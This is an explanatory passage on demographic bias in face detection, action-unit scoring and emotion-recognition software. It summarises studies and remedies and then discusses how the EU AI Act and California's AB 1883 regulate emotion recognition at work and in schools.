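The accuracy figures for each step are averages over everyone in a test, so a program can score well and still fail some groups much more often than others. Researchers have found such differences in detecting faces, identifying action units and labelling emotions. Some come from the software, and others from the people who labelled the training photographs.

### Faces the detector misses

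A program cannot analyse a face it doesn't find. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, studied detection with 16,256 photographs from the WIDER FACE benchmark. One person labelled every face by perceived ethnicity and sex. The team left out photographs with extremely small, blurred or hidden faces, and made sure that the test images were about equally difficult for each group. They then trained YOLOv5, a general object detector, several times, leaving out a different ethnic group each time. The table shows the share of faces YOLOv5 found.

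| Left out of training | Asian | Black | Indian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian faces | 92.0% | 85.7% | 91.5% | 89.5% |
| Black faces | 91.1% | 83.5% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Indian faces | 90.8% | 86.5% | 92.0% | 89.4% |

The detector found Black people's faces least often in every case, including when it trained on all four groups. Including Black faces in training narrowed the gap with White faces from 6.5 points to between 3 and 4. About 71% of the training images show White people, yet the detector found Asian and Indian faces slightly more often than White faces.

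In a separate experiment, the detector found 76% of women's faces and 73% of men's. Even when trained without any women, it found women slightly more often. Earlier findings on sex conflict, with one study reporting an advantage for women and another for men, but Moussi and colleagues note that studies consistently find darker-skinned people at a disadvantage. OpenFace uses other detectors, so its gap may differ in size. A face that fills the screen on a video call is also easier to find than one in a crowd.

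### The same movement on two resting faces

Suppose a program reports AU4 (lowered brows) whenever its intensity score reaches 1.0. A woman on a video call has low brows, and the program gives her resting face 0.8. Her colleague has high brows and gets 0.2. Both then lower their brows by the same amount, which adds 0.4 to each score. Her score rises to 1.2 and her colleague's to 0.6, so the program reports AU4 only for her.

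| | Score at rest | Score after the movement | AU4 reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 0.8 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Her colleague | 0.2 | 0.6 | No |

Her colleague would have to lower his brows four times as far as she would to reach the threshold. The program also produces more false alarms for her. If the scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2, it will report AU4 in about 16% of the frames in which her face is at rest, and in almost none of the frames in which his is.

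Person normalisation subtracts each person's resting score, so both movements would count as 0.4. The program would then treat the two people equally, but the developer would have to lower the threshold, because 1.0 would miss both movements. With only a single photograph of a person, the program also has no resting score to subtract.

Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, compared OpenFace with expert coding of 24,600 photographs from the EmotioNet collection. OpenFace was less accurate on AU4 for men (85.4%) than for women (92.8%). Its accuracy was almost the same for both sexes on AU12 (88.7% for men, 88.5% for women) and AU6 (85.9% and 86.0%). Accuracy depends partly on how often each group frowns, so the AU4 figures don't show whether OpenFace missed more frowns on men or reported more false ones.

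Training data can also create differences. In *Uncovering the Bias in Facial Expressions* (2020), Deuschel, Finzel and Rieger trained the same network on three groups of 37 people and tested it on ten women and ten men. The table gives F1 scores averaged over action units.

| Trained on | Tested on women | Tested on men |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Men | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.54 | 0.60 |

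Training only on men hurt the results for women, but the reverse was not true. Deuschel and colleagues suspect this is because the women's appearance varied more, for example in hairstyle. When they checked which parts of a picture the network relied on, they found that a fringe over the forehead could count as evidence against AU1 (raising the inner brows).

A network trained on 104 people with lighter skin detected facial movements with an F1 score of 0.63 on other lighter-skinned people and 0.55 on 19 people with darker skin. There were too few darker-skinned people to include in training, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap came from leaving them out. Differences in how often each group made the movements could also have contributed to the gap, because F1 depends on that frequency.

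On the BP4D recordings, *Towards Fair Affective Robotics* (2021) reports fairness scores for AU detection of 0.962 by gender and 0.855 by race, where 1 means that detection works equally well for all groups. BP4D includes only 41 people, so a few unusual faces could account for much of the larger racial gap.

### Labels that depend on who is frowning

A network that learns emotions from labelled photographs also learns the annotators' habits. Chen and Joo tested whether annotators give men and women the same label when their faces make the same movements. They used OpenFace to find the action units in five collections, then compared how often annotators had labelled men and women "happy" when their faces showed AUs 6 and 12, and "angry" when they showed AU4.

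| Collection | "Happy", men | "Happy", women | "Angry", men | "Angry", women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet (web) | 77.8% | 86.0% | 28.7% | 11.2% |
| RAF-DB (web) | 80.8% | 90.5% | 29.5% | 6.1% |
| ExpW (web) | 80.1% | 87.0% | 14.5% | 12.6% |
| KDEF (laboratory) | 83.8% | 77.1% | 40.5% | 46.5% |
| Chicago Face Database (laboratory) | 88.4% | 89.0% | 100% | 93.3% |

In all three web collections, annotators were more likely to call a smiling woman happy than a smiling man. In AffectNet and RAF-DB, they were also much more likely to call a frowning man angry than a frowning woman. In ExpW, the difference for frowns was small and could be due to chance. Chen and Joo found no reliable gender difference in the laboratory collections, where people posed particular expressions and experts often checked the pictures.

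The figures for anger are probably less reliable than those for happiness. Because OpenFace's accuracy on AU4 differed by sex, Chen and Joo gave men and women separate thresholds. This made the accuracies nearly equal, at 85.7% and 85.5%, but almost entirely by lowering the program's accuracy for women. If the new threshold produced more false frowns on women, the program counted some women as frowning who were not, and annotators had good reason not to call them angry. Men may also frown harder in web photographs, or combine frowns with other signs of anger. The comparison for smiles doesn't have this threshold problem, and its gap of 7 to 10 points is harder to explain away.

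Annotators also favoured younger people. In AffectNet, when only AU12 was present, they labelled 70.5% of under-40s "happy", compared with 58.4% of older people. Chen and Joo found no consistent pattern by race, but they tested race only for "happy", so the result doesn't rule out a racial bias in labels such as "angry".

A network can learn the same bias. Chen and Joo trained one on ExpW and tested it on laboratory photographs in which 36.3% of each sex were happy. It classified 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men as happy. After they changed some of the training labels so that men and women with the same action units were equally likely to be labeled "happy", the figures were 36.6% and 36.0%.

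The mix of photographs in the training data can strengthen such a bias. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor, 2025) used software to estimate the age, sex and race of people in four web collections, including AffectNet and RAF-DB. Men made up about 62% of the faces but 81% of those labelled "anger". A network trained on these collections could therefore improve its score by treating a masculine face as weak evidence of anger.

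### Smiling people labelled as negative

Lauren Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018) is a well-known early test of racial bias in emotion software. She ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Both attributed more negative emotions to Black players than to White players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier even when they smiled as much as White players, while Microsoft's service rated them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. The test set was small and included only two racial groups, and both services have changed since.

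In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) tested newer programs on more groups. They ran two networks, one trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB, on FairFace, a large collection of photographs with seven observed racial groups. In a sample of 2,650 images from the results, many of the people the networks had labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous were smiling or had a neutral face.

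| Observed group | Smiling, among faces labelled negative | Neutral, among faces labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |

The difference from White people was significant for every other group on neutral faces. On smiling faces, it was not significant for Latino or Middle Eastern people.

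These percentages measure what share of the negative labels went to smiling people, not how often the networks misread a smile. Suppose a network wrongly labels 5% of smiling faces negative and also labels 10% of all other faces negative, whatever the person's race. In a group where 500 of 1,000 people smile, it labels 25 smiling people and 50 others negative, so 33% of the negative labels go to smiling people. In a group where 400 of 1,000 smile, it labels 20 smiling people and 60 others negative, and the share is 25%. A modest difference in how often people smile in the photographs could therefore produce a gap like the one between Black and White people. To rule this out, an audit would have to start from the smiling faces in each group and count how many the network labels negative.

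Khan and Stinson also checked the training photographs, and judged 46.5% of a sample from AffectNet and 35.3% of a sample from RAF-DB to be posed. They counted a smile as posed if the cheeks weren't raised, and also looked for known actors, plain backgrounds and studio lighting. The rule for smiles is doubtful, since a strong AU12 raises the cheeks by itself. But even a rough figure of 40% suggests that many supposedly natural expressions were performed for a camera. Only 4% of the sampled images showed people with the darkest skin tones, too few to test whether annotators had labelled them differently.

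Cabanas, Pedro and Mery (2025), in *TrustSkin*, found that only about 2% of AffectNet faces had dark skin. For a network they trained on the collection, F1 differed by up to 0.08 between skin-tone groups and recall by up to 0.11. The result depended on how they measured skin tone. A common measure is the individual typology angle:

angle = arctan((L − 50) ÷ b)

where L is lightness from 0 to 100 and b is how yellow the skin is. If L is 65 and b is 15, the angle is 45 degrees, which counts as light skin. If dim light lowers L to 50, the angle falls to 0, and the same person moves into a much darker group. Cabanas and colleagues suggest that audits based on this angle may overlook errors on darker-skinned people. Moussi and colleagues chose to label ethnicity instead, partly because lighting had given Barack Obama different skin tones in two of their photographs.

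### Why equal accuracy can hide unequal errors

A program can be equally accurate for men and women but make different kinds of mistakes about each. In *Gender Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Pain Detection*, Green, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained four programs on video of 13 women and 12 men with shoulder pain. The table gives error rates calculated from their counts, with men first.

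| Program | Accuracy | Pain missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 95.3% / 94.8% | 17.0% / 9.4% | 3.0% / 3.9% |
| SVM with a curved boundary | 97.3% / 97.0% | 18.6% / 9.5% | 0.7% / 1.0% |
| Convolutional network | 96.9% / 95.9% | 14.5% / 6.5% | 1.7% / 3.4% |
| Vision transformer | 98.3% / 97.9% | 5.2% / 2.6% | 1.3% / 2.0% |

The SVM with a curved boundary has almost the same accuracy for both sexes, but it misses men's pain twice as often as women's. The convolutional network raises false alarms about women twice as often, although its accuracy differs by only one point. This can happen because accuracy mixes two kinds of error:

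accuracy = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)(1 − f)

where p is the share of frames that show pain, m is the share of those that the program misses, and f is the share of pain-free frames in which it reports pain. Pain appears in 11.5% of the men's frames and 23.2% of the women's. Missing a large share of the men's pain therefore hardly lowers their accuracy, because most of their frames contain no pain to miss.

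Researchers use several measures of fairness, each of which requires something different to be equal across groups:

- Equal accuracy: the share of correct answers.
- Equal opportunity: recall.
- Equalised odds: both recall and the false-alarm rate.
- Demographic parity: the share of people or frames that get the label.
- Predictive parity: precision.

A program generally cannot satisfy all of these at once if the groups differ in how often they are in pain. Even a perfect pain detector would fail demographic parity here, because it would report pain in twice as many of the women's frames. Equal opportunity probably matters most for a hospital patient who cannot speak, since a missed case can mean no painkillers. False alarms may matter more for a driver or an employee.

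The pain study probably overstates how well such programs would work on new patients, because the same 25 people appeared in both training and test data. "Pain" also meant a score that the dataset's developers calculated from the human coding:

pain = AU4 + the higher of AU6 and AU7 + the higher of AU9 and AU10 + AU43

Any score above zero counted as pain, so a man in severe pain who kept his face still would count as pain-free. A program that labeled him pain-free would count as correct.

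### Older faces, facial palsy, Parkinson's disease and autism

Older people are rare in the training data. People over 54 made up about 1% of the faces that Hosseini and colleagues examined. *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (2025) describes a 2021 test of four commercial systems on posed photographs of young, middle-aged and older adults. All four did best on the young and worst on the old. According to *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025), the gap was particularly clear for angry and neutral faces. Too little training data is one likely cause. Wrinkles and folds can also look like facial movements, and they affect human judges too.

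Facial palsy weakens or paralyses facial muscles, often on one side. *Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy* reports an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which 45 patients showed six emotions. A network not trained on palsy patients recognised 23.9% of the expressions, not far above the 16.7% expected from guessing. After training on patients, it recognised 66.6%. Accuracy still fell with severity, from 72.2% for mild palsy to 65.8% for moderate and 61.7% for severe.

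Earlier steps can also fail on these patients. In *Comprehensive assessment of facial paralysis based on facial animation units*, a classifier missed a patient's raised eyebrows, although the same system's separate grading showed that both brows had moved well. One suggested cause is facial asymmetry. In *Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Symmetry and Emotions in Facial Palsy Patients*, the facial landmarks had to be corrected by hand.

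Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement, which can make people look indifferent or sad when they aren't. A program could correctly report that such a patient hasn't smiled, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the patient isn't enjoying the conversation. Many autistic people make less eye contact, so a gaze-based attention score could be too low when they are listening closely. These problems follow from how the systems work, but a clinic or school would need to run its own tests to find out how often they occur.

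### How well the remedies work

Collecting more varied training data helps most when a group's faces differ greatly from the rest, as with facial palsy. Otherwise, the gains are smaller. Adding Black faces to the training data reduced the gap in face detection but did not remove it, and Deuschel and colleagues' network still did better on men after training on both sexes. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing images, barely changed the racial fairness score on BP4D (from 0.855 to 0.858) and lowered the gender score from 0.962 to 0.941. Hosseini and colleagues cite several studies in which bias persisted after researchers had dealt with problems in the data. In their own comparison of seven networks, some of the more accurate were also among the more biased.

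Balancing training images for pain can unbalance them for sex. Green and colleagues started with almost equal numbers of images of men (14,413) and women (14,606). They then created extra images of pain so that images with and without pain would be equally common. Because the women showed pain more often, this left 20,630 images of men and 27,384 of women.

Separate thresholds can equalise a chosen error rate but leave the program less accurate for one group and hardly more accurate for the other. In the AU4 result, accuracy rose by 0.3 points for men and fell by 7.3 points for women, which a report that the program is now "fair" would hide.

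Chen and Joo also tried changing the training itself. Their method compares three faces: i and j, which have the same action units, and k, which has different ones. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

penalty = max(0, |fᵢ − fⱼ|² − |fᵢ − fₖ|² + α)

where f is the network's internal description of a face and α is a margin. The penalty is zero only if the two faces with the same movements are closer together than the mismatched pair, by at least the margin. This pushes the network to describe a smiling man and a smiling woman in similar ways, even if annotators gave them different labels.

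In the balanced test, the network called women happy 5.9 points more often than men without the penalty, and adding the penalty reduced the gap to 0.6 points. Three of the four existing methods reduced it to between 2.9 and 4.6 points, and the other increased it to 7.6. With a smaller network and less training data, the new method reduced the gap from 7.9 points to 2.8. Results varied by two or three points between runs, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The method also depends on the AU detector treating both groups alike, which OpenFace did for smiles but not for frowns.

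*Towards Fair Affective Robotics* reports that, on the BP4D dataset, methods that learn about groups one after another had the highest accuracy for most groups. But a method designed to remove information about gender or race from the network's features produced more even results across groups.

Other methods correct a program's output after training. In *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025), Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues tested one on 84,602 photographs of women that annotators had marked as attractive or not. The program rated darker-skinned women as attractive less often, and for the darkest skin tones it exaggerated the bias in the labels. The researchers divided skin tones into groups based on where the differences were largest, then adjusted the scores in each group towards a common distribution. This reduced the dependence of the predictions on skin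 tone from 0.126 to 0.039 (0 means none), but also lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 78.1%. Using six standard skin-tone groups reduced the dependence only to 0.095. To apply the correction, the program has to estimate each person's skin tone, which some users may not accept.

### Errors that a better detector would repeat

Better software could detect Black people's faces more often, allow for low brows and place landmarks correctly on a face with palsy. Researchers can check each of these results against something visible in the picture.

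An emotion label offers no such check if the annotators were biased. Suppose annotators call 90% of smiling women happy and 80% of men with the same smile. A network trained to match the labels as closely as possible will learn to assign a 0.9 probability of happiness to the women and 0.8 to the men. Using a larger network or a sharper camera would reproduce this difference more precisely. If developers removed the difference, the improved network would fit the labels less well and could score worse when tested against them.

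The 1.2 points of accuracy that Shilova and colleagues gave up are ambiguous for the same reason. Accuracy there meant agreement with labels they describe as biased, so some of the lost points may have been agreement with the bias. The correction made the program's answers depend less on skin tone, but it could not establish whether a woman is attractive.

Developers can reduce annotator bias by testing on laboratory faces, as Chen and Joo did, or by recruiting a more varied group of annotators. But even unbiased annotators would record only the emotion they perceive, and might all label a man with Parkinson's disease "sad" when he isn't.

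## Where the technology is used and what the law allows

The harm a wrong label does depends on the decision someone bases on it. In a study of thousands of faces, one face wrongly labelled "sad" hardly changes the average, but the same mistake in a job interview could lead to a rejection. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have concentrated on places where somebody has power over the person being filmed, mainly workplaces and, in the EU, schools.

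### Research and clinics

Researchers usually average the scores across a group. Choi and colleagues used them to compare how joy and sadness show on Korean faces, and nobody treated a participant differently because of a score.

Clinics use facial scores to make decisions about individuals. PainChek is an Australian phone app for people who cannot describe their pain, such as those with advanced dementia. It films the face for a few seconds and looks for nine movements associated with pain. A carer then answers questions about the person's voice, movements and behaviour, and the combined score helps staff decide whether to give pain relief. The facial movements make up only nine of the 42 items, so missing one changes the score by one point.

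### Hiring interviews and two withdrawals

HireVue, an American company, sold software that scored job applicants' recorded video answers, partly from their facial movements. Employers used the scores to choose whom to consider further. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate HireVue. The company announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis, though it continued to score applicants' words. It explained that the visual data added little to its software's analysis of those words.

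In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its Face service, one of the two that Rhue had tested for racial bias, would stop inferring emotions. Microsoft closed the feature to new customers at once and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. It cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, doubts about whether the inferences hold across regions and groups, and privacy. It made an exception for an app that describes their surroundings to blind people.

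### Monitoring at work

Other companies still sell such tools. *AB 1883* (2026), an analysis for California lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes employers who use webcams to track eye movements, posture and facial expressions and judge whether staff are paying attention. Many workers know that their employer monitors them but don't know how closely or what happens to the data.

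The cases named in the analysis involve voices, not faces. According to the California Federation of Labor Unions, call centres for the insurers MetLife and Humana used software from Cogito, now part of Verint, to check that staff sounded happy and receptive. Supervisors received a report showing which workers the software had corrected most often. The federation sponsored the bill, so it is not a neutral source. It doesn't report whether anyone lost pay or a job as a result.

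The analysis also describes SmartCap, a headband that measures brain waves to warn workers of fatigue. Its maker sells it as a safety device, but the employer owns the data and can set up its own reports, so it can also use the headband to monitor staff.

### Schools, exams, borders and stations

In 2018 a secondary school in Hangzhou, China, used classroom cameras that scanned pupils' faces about every 30 seconds and sorted their expressions into categories such as happy, angry and surprised. Teachers received information about pupils who seemed inattentive. The system drew strong criticism in China and abroad.

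Exam software usually flags signs of cheating, such as a candidate repeatedly looking away from the screen. A flag can lead to an accusation of misconduct, so if nobody reviews the recording, a candidate who looked at the ceiling to think could be accused. In 2021 the American company ProctorU stopped selling a version that relied on software alone because universities reviewed too few of the flagged recordings.

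iBorderCtrl, a research project funded by the EU from 2016 to 2019, tried to detect lies at borders. Volunteers answered questions from an animated border guard while software looked for signs of deception in their faces. The project tested its equipment in Hungary, Greece and Latvia, but the results did not decide who could cross, and the EU did not adopt the system.

Network Rail, which runs Britain's main stations, tested cameras that estimated passengers' age, sex and emotions with Amazon's image software. Documents released in 2024 listed advertising and measuring passenger satisfaction as possible uses. The supplier said it had stopped the emotion analysis during the trial. The analysis does not seem to have led to any decisions about individual passengers.

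### What the EU counts as emotion recognition

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024 defines an emotion recognition system as one meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data come from measuring the body or behaviour, and include facial images and voices. A system that looked for an intention to deceive, as iBorderCtrl did, would therefore meet this definition.

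In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the practices the Act bans. They are not binding, as Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* notes, but regulators are likely to start from them. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), a law firm's summary of the draft, gives the example of a broadcaster that counts how often its newsreaders smile. This becomes emotion recognition only when the broadcaster concludes from the smiles that a newsreader is happy. Freshfields, another law firm, adds that the guidelines do not count physical states such as pain and fatigue as emotions.

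| What the software reports | Emotion recognition under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| The lip corners have gone up (AU12) | No |
| The person is smiling | No |
| The person is happy, because of the smile | Yes |
| The person is tired or in pain | No |
| The writer of an email is angry, judging by its wording | No, because text is not biometric data |

Like FACS, the Act thus distinguishes a facial movement from its meaning. An employer who ran OpenFace on the woman's video call and recorded AU4 would not be using emotion recognition, but one who recorded "angry" would. The employer's purpose also matters, so collecting AU4 scores to find angry staff should still count as emotion recognition, even if the word "angry" is never recorded.

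Anyone who checks the video can see a smile, but they have to infer happiness. The Act's preamble gives a practical reason for excluding tiredness, which is that systems that detect fatigue in pilots and drivers can prevent accidents. The definition doesn't depend on accuracy, so software that reports pain falls outside it even if it misses most of the facial movements, as FaceReader did in the heat-pain study.

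The treatment of smiles also leaves a gap in the law. A shop could count its cashiers' smiles, without inferring any emotion, and reward those who smile most. A cashier who smiles less because of Parkinson's disease or facial palsy would lose out and have to rely on equality or data protection law.

### The ban at work and in education

The AI Act prohibits anyone from selling or using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines*, a workplace is any setting where people work, including shops, cars and temporary sites. HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* lists examples from the guidelines:

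- A supermarket may not use cameras to track whether its employees are happy.
- A call centre may not track its employees' emotions with webcams or voice recognition.
- An employer may not infer the emotional tone of a team from its video calls.
- The ban also covers recruitment and probation, so it would apply to an interview system that inferred applicants' emotions.

The guidelines allow such tools for personal training if the results do not reach the people responsible for human resources. For example, a nervous employee could use one to practise a presentation. The reports that the MetLife and Humana supervisors are said to have received would probably break this condition.

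Under the guidelines, the ban on emotion recognition in schools covers software that infers pupils' interest or attention from their faces. It does not cover eye tracking that only checks where an exam candidate is looking. The Act separately classes software that detects cheating in exams as high-risk.

The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. Under the guidelines, therapy can qualify, but general monitoring of well-being, including stress at work, does not. The safety exception covers only the protection of life and health, so a shop could not use it to look for nervous employees who might be stealing. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

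### Rules for shops, games and the police

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal under the AI Act, but every such system counts as high-risk. Its provider will have to manage risks, document how the system works, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines classify smartwatches that detect feelings as high-risk, according to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*.

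Organisations that use these systems must also tell people about them. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this duty covers both live analysis and later analysis of recordings, and applies to everyone exposed to the system, including children. A computer game that reads players' emotions could tell them so in a message before it starts. The AI Act does not require the message to explain why the company reads emotions, though data protection law does. Police can use emotion recognition without telling people if the law permits its use to detect, prevent or investigate crime, with appropriate safeguards.

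The EU changed the timetable in July 2026. Technical standards and national supervision were not ready, which made compliance harder than expected, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* gives the new date for high-risk systems of this type, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended article, which includes the date of the ban.

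| Rule | Applies from | Changed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | No |
| Duty to tell people | 2 August 2026 | No |
| Duties for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Yes, from 2 August 2026 |

A shop that reads its customers' emotions has to put up a notice, but its supplier doesn't have to meet the AI Act's accuracy and oversight requirements until December 2027. The shop also needs a legal basis under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system can fall outside the AI Act's bans and still be unlawful under the GDPR.

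### California's AB 1883

California's AB 1883 prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict an individual's emotional state, or to collect data from the nervous system. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), is now Chapter 853 of the Statutes of 2026.

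California laws generally take effect on 1 January of the following year unless they specify otherwise (*California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, 2026). AB 1883 sets no starting date, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

It is broader than the EU ban because it is not limited to biometric data, so using software that infers anger from employees' messages could break it. But it is narrower in whom it protects. It covers employees but not pupils or customers, nor, on a plain reading, job applicants or independent contractors. An earlier version included contractors, but business groups objected.

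Government employers, including cities and the University of California, must also comply. An exemption covers work on aircraft and on products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes, but only where the employer reasonably needs the tool to comply with a federal law, regulation or binding contract.

The safety clause is harder to interpret. Under it, the ban does not prevent an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety", or from using one that does neither of the prohibited things. This could mean that a safety tool may infer emotions, or only that ordinary safety cameras remain legal. The bill's history supports the first reading. In April 2026 the clause protected safety tools only if they did not infer emotions, and legislators later removed that condition. But the ban would have little effect if an employer could avoid it by merely citing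 safety, so a court might require a real safety need.

The penalty is up to $500 per violation, but the law does not define what counts as one violation. For a company that monitored 200 drivers, the maximum would be $100,000 if each driver counted as one violation, but $25 million if each driver counted as a separate violation on each of 250 working days. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and can also ask a court to stop the monitoring and award punitive damages. According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, Senate amendments removed employees' right to sue.

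### A lorry camera that also reports stress

Suppose a haulage company installs a camera that sounds an alarm when a driver's eyes stay closed too long. The camera also estimates stress from the driver's face and sends his manager a weekly score.

The alarm is legal under the EU's AI Act because drowsiness is a physical state, and EU vehicle rules require new lorries to have some form of drowsiness warning. The stress score is harder to justify because the cab is a workplace, the score comes from biometric data, and the guidelines do not count general stress monitoring as a health or safety measure.

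Fear raises the heart rate and is plainly an emotion, so the company could not show that stress is physical, like fatigue, just by arguing that it raises the heart rate too. An argument that stressed drivers have more accidents would better justify warning the driver immediately than sending his manager a weekly report, which comes too late to prevent a crash.

In California, the alarm will remain legal because it does not infer an emotional state. The stress score will probably be illegal from January 2027, although the law does not define "emotional state" and the company could invoke the safety clause. The company's argument would be weaker if the manager used the scores to decide who got a bonus.

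| Function | EU AI Act | California, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness alarm for the driver | Allowed | Allowed |
| Weekly drowsiness report to the manager | Outside the emotion ban | Outside AB 1883 |
| Weekly stress score to the manager | Banned | Probably banned |
| Headband that detects fatigue from brain waves | Outside the emotion ban | Banned unless the safety clause covers it |

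The drowsiness report could still be unfair to a driver whose eyelids naturally droop. In the EU, the company would have to justify the report under the GDPR, and the AI Act classes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk. In California, another of the new laws, SB 947, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to dismiss or discipline a worker. If the manager relied mainly on the report, a person would have to check it against other relevant information.

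The company could switch off the stress score and keep the alarm with little loss of safety, since the alarm works without the score and is supported by much better evidence.

### Arguments for a ban

Supporters of bans make two arguments that lead to different conclusions. One is that the technology doesn't work well enough. The AI Act's preamble says its reliability, specificity and generalisability are limited, and these are three of the four conditions that Barrett and colleagues set for inferring emotion from a face. The California unions add that biased training data could lead software to label some ways of speaking as aggressive. If accuracy were the only problem, lawmakers should lift the bans once the software worked well enough.

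The other argument is about privacy and power, and it would grow stronger with better software, because a more accurate system would expose more of an employee's feelings. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported AB 1883, argued that how people feel on a given day is part of their privacy, and that employers hire people's services, not their bodies. Consent offers little protection, because someone who needs the job cannot easily refuse. This explains why the EU treats work and school more strictly than a computer game, which a player can stop playing.

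### Arguments for regulated use

Business groups told California's legislators that a blanket ban would prevent legitimate uses, such as detecting unsafe driving, recognising shouting or calls for help, and flagging inappropriate behaviour towards customers. They preferred rules on how employers use the technology, especially when someone's job is at stake.

Most of these examples do not need emotion recognition. A microphone can detect a shout without classifying the person as angry or afraid, and a camera can detect closed eyes. The objection was stronger against earlier versions of the bill, which also restricted facial recognition and the analysis of how people walk.

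The case for regulated use is stronger where the person benefits. A blind person may want to know how a friend's face looks, and a patient in therapy may agree to a recording that only the therapist sees. Regulation can allow these uses while requiring evidence of accuracy. A notice alone protects people less well, because a passenger who reads at the station entrance that cameras are estimating her emotions may have no other way to get to work.

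### Arguments over research exemptions

Researchers have to run these systems on people to learn how often they fail. Studies did this when they compared FaceReader with human coders or found that results differed between groups. Participants in such studies can normally refuse or withdraw, and an ethics committee reviews the plans. A ban that covered this research would make sellers' claims harder to challenge.

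The AI Act's research exemption covers only systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, because a company could otherwise present a product trial as research. iBorderCtrl was a research project, but its purpose was to develop a tool for border guards. A separate exemption covers testing before a product goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. A university that uses software also sold to advertisers cannot assume that the research exemption applies.

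AB 1883 has no research exemption, though most studies don't need one because their participants are not the researchers' employees. The University of California, however, is an employer under the law. If its researchers wanted to test stress-detection software on the university's nurses, they might have to rely on the safety clause, because the law makes no exception for volunteers.
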